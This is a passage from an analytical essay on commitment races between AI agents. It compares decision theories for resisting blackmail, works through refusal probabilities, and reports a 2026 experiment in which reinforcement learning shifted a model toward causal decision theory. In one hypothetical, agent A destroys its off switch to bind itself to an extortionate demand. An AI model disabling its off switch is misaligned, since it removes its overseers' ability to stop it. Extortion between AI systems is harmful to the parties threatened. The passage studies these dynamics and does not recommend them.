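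Schwarz also describes a man who is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure it would make his life miserable, but he believes his father followed functional decision theory when facing the same choice. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist. Since he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, the theory recommends having the child, and he ends up much worse off than a causal agent would.

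A functional agent also has to imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an answer it does not give. Schwarz objects that there is no good account of how to reason from such an impossible assumption, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares leave this open. Developers who wanted a functional agent might therefore have to settle for a rough approximation.

Schwarz's alternative is to keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. A causal agent with enough pride would rather ruin itself and the blackmailer than pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. Suppose C values defying an unfair demand at 6 units. A fight is then worth 26 to C, so it refuses 25. But A could demand 73, and C would accept the remaining 27. Defiance would have to be worth at least 30 units to C to hold A to an equal split.

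### When refusal only starts a fight

Neither pride nor functional decision theory helps if A has already locked in an unconditional demand. An agent using functional decision theory would yield if it were sure of this, as any updateless agent would. Pride is the cruder protection because a proud causal agent would still fight.

Refusal can still discourage future unconditional demands. A's demand for 75 stops being better than an equal split once about 45% of possible targets refuse. But actors who have already bound themselves can't withdraw their demands. Suppose A destroyed its off switch when 80% of targets would yield, so that it could expect 64 units from each encounter. If only 20% of the targets it meets later would yield, it can expect 31 units from each, and it can't stop making the demand. Resistance that spreads late will therefore prevent some new demands but cause conflict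 with actors already committed to theirs.

### Refusing some of the time

C doesn't have to refuse every time to make a large demand unprofitable. Suppose it accepts a demand for D units with probability q. A can then expect qD + 20(1 − q), which is no better than an equal split if

q ≤ 30 / (D − 20)

For a demand of 75, the limit is 30/55, or about 54.5%. The table gives the limit for several demands, and what C can expect to get if it accepts at that rate and A makes the demand anyway.

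| A's demand | C's share if it accepts | Highest chance of accepting | C's expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 86% | 41.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 75% | 35.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 54.5% | 22.7 |
| 79 | 21 | 51% | 20.5 |

If A isn't deterred from demanding 75, C loses about 2.3 units on average under this policy compared with accepting, whereas it would lose 5 by refusing every time. For a demand of 60, C loses 5 units on average under the policy and 20 by always refusing. The policy is therefore worth adopting even if C thinks A's demand is very likely to be unconditional. For a demand of 75, C gains on average if it thinks the chance that the demand is unconditional is below about 92%, compared with 83% if it always refuses.

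Losing less is especially useful if the two sides disagree about what is fair. If A sincerely believes that it deserves 55 units, C's policy leads to a fight about one time in seven, while refusing every unequal demand would always lead to one. But each fight still destroys 60 units, so if A keeps demanding 75, the two sides together lose about 27 units on average.

C also needs a way to hold itself to the policy. If it draws lots and the result is to refuse, C, as a causal agent, would rather ignore the result and take the 25 units. C would therefore have to hand the decision to a device it can't overrule, and show A the device before A commits.

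C also has to know how much a fight is worth to A. If it is worth 30 units instead of 20, C can accept a demand for 75 at most about 44% of the time. To be safe, C could accept only 40% of the time, which would raise its average loss from 2.3 units to 3.

### Whether resistance would end the race

Kokotajlo later became fairly optimistic that capable AI systems would handle commitment races better than people do. He argued that bullying tempts only an actor that is confident it will meet pure consequentialists. Evolution and culture have given most agents defences against exploitation, so they don't begin as pure consequentialists, and an agent that understands the race has a reason to stop being a pure consequentialist. A bully would then waste resources on targets that won't give in, and might provoke the others into joining forces against it.

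Joint opposition would make A's demand much riskier. If other parties helped C and added 30 units to A's losses, a fight would be worth −10 to A. Demanding 75 would then be worthwhile for A only if more than about 71% of targets would yield, up from 55%.

Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could also check its plans for signs that someone is exploiting it, and put off thinking in detail about possible bullies until it has adopted a sound bargaining policy. He still considers the problem one of his top priorities, partly because people might build naive consequentialists by mistake.

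It is unclear how much protection AI systems would get from learning human habits. People often give in to threats, for example by paying ransoms. Kokotajlo points out that kidnapping is still uncommon because governments suppress it. A multipolar world may have no equivalent of a government, so this comparison is less reassuring for C.

DiGiovanni doubts that updateless agents would avoid the race either. C's resistance deters A only if A adjusts its demand to C's policy. But A may refuse to adjust, as C does, because whoever adjusts loses bargaining power. The two are then back to making demands in ignorance of each other.

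Suppose both are updateless and each chooses its policy from its own initial beliefs. A believes that 70% of the agents it might meet would yield, so it expects 58.5 units from demanding 75 and adopts that policy. C believes that half of such demands are compliance-dependent threats, so it expects 35 units from refusing and 25 from accepting, and decides to refuse. Each has chosen the best policy given its beliefs, but they fight and can expect only 20 units each.

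They might avoid this by learning more about each other before they choose. But the more an agent lets its policy depend on what it learns, the more its rivals can gain by committing first. An agent that settles its policy at once avoids this problem but has to guess about a world it hardly knows. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats a decision to become updateless as a commitment in its own right, which would make it a move in the race to commit first.

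Two updateless agents could also coordinate if their reasoning were so similar that C's choice of a moderate policy meant A would choose one too. Exact copies might manage this, but there is much less reason to expect it of systems that have different values and were built by different developers.

### The argument that superintelligence could solve it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online essay, argues that superintelligent systems wouldn't need to rush. An agent's only pressing deadline is when it looks at others' commitments. Until then, it can think carefully and choose a moderate demand. It can also choose penalties that increase gradually if the demands are incompatible, so a small overlap doesn't lead to war.

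In the essay's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Without the extra penalty, a side could demand 70% at no risk, in the hope that the other had demanded only 30%.

This works well only if the overlap is small. Under the same rule, if both sides demanded 60%, each would get 20%, which is as bad as the fight in the 100-unit example. If both demanded two thirds or more, neither would get anything.

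On April 13, 2025, the essay's author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent would gain by adding an exception to its policy: it yields to anyone who made an immovable demand without knowing about the exception. These actors would have made their demands anyway, so the exception doesn't encourage them. But if many agents adopt it, making an immovable demand in ignorance becomes a winning strategy, and the race can start again.

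A reader of the essay argued that refusing could still discourage such demands. On this view, C's refusal punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, even though the mechanism itself can no longer respond. Whoever made that decision may have based it on how they expected targets like C to behave. This is plausible if A thought about its targets at all, but refusing wouldn't discourage someone who ignored them.

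The essay is also mainly about AI systems in distant parts of the universe, which learn about each other only by running simulations. Such a system can easily put off running them. But C shares a world with A, and A will do its best to make sure C sees the mechanism.

### How soon resistance could arrive

A causal agent could turn itself into a Son of CDT as soon as it can rewrite its own code and expects rivals to read the new code. Developers could make it resistant even sooner, and some current models express views that favour resistance. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a write-up of a 2026 experiment, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 trials. A system that acted on this preference would refuse even in Retro Blackmail, but a stated preference is weak evidence of what a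 model would do under a real threat.

The experiment shows that training can push the other way. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma played against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers scored each attempt in a group of 16 by how it would do on average against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

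If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. The training therefore strengthens defection, even though the copies would do better if they all cooperated.

Training Kimi on simple games changed its answers to abstract questions. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way.

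The effect on ordinary models could be much smaller. The training games closely resembled the philosophical problem, and developers might easily reverse the effect with further training. Some readers pointed out that the scoring rewarded attempts only for beating the rest of their group, so even functional decision theory might recommend defecting.

The direction of the change fits earlier theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning behaves when rewards depend on predictions of the agent. One reader of the Kimi experiment took their work to imply this result. But the result depends on the training setup. A comment on a Redwood Research blog post notes that training would not lead to causal behaviour if developers fixed the random choices so that two copies always acted alike.

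Companies also have a commercial reason to make copies of a model cooperate. Readers of the Kimi experiment disagreed about which decision theory this would produce. One expected something like Son of CDT, which would be good enough for a company's purposes. Another thought it would push models towards functional, updateless or evidential decision theory, because these are the main cooperative theories that models already know. C would be safer from old predictions if the second reader is right and the model ends up with a functional theory.

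Without deliberate training, a causal attitude might last. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, and asks how far the attitudes of future AI systems might depend on those of earlier systems and people. Retro Blackmail helps to explain why such attitudes would not correct themselves. C will discover in a fight if it is wrong about the strength of A's weapons, but if it loses 25 units because A predicted that it would yield, it sees no mistake. By its own standards, C chose well and A's demand was bad luck, and becoming more intelligent would not by itself change that judgement.

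Competition might correct only part of the problem. Agents benefit from resistance that rivals can see, because it deters threats. They gain nothing by resisting rivals who never check whether an agent is resistant, or who made their predictions long ago. Competition therefore favours agents that behave like Son of CDT, and gives them little reason to resist these other rivals too.

### Which early gains would survive

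Suppose the resource yields 100 units a year. In year 1, A reads C's code and binds itself to demanding 75 units a year for five years. C rewrites itself in year 3, but A still collects 25 units a year more than an equal split would give it until the end of year 5, or 125 extra units in all. C then sends proof of its new policy before A can renew the demand, and A settles for an equal split. If A had bound itself for 40 years, it would have collected 1,000 extra units, and C's change in year 3 would not have reduced that total.

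Gains that A has turned into fortified territory or better weapons can last even longer, because a disposition to refuse demands doesn't make C better at attacking. A proud C might attack anyway if its pride extended to old injustices.

The time available to early committers depends on how quickly resistance spreads. Suppose that 10% of targets now refuse any demand for more than half, and that this share rises by 10 percentage points a year. New unconditional demands for 60 units would stop being worthwhile after about a year and a half. New demands for 75 would remain worthwhile for about three and a half years, because they gain more when they succeed and so need fewer targets to yield. An actor that bound itself for decades while such demands were still worthwhile could keep its gains from the targets that had already yielded, but its commitment mechanism would also start fights with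 newcomers that refused regardless of the consequences.
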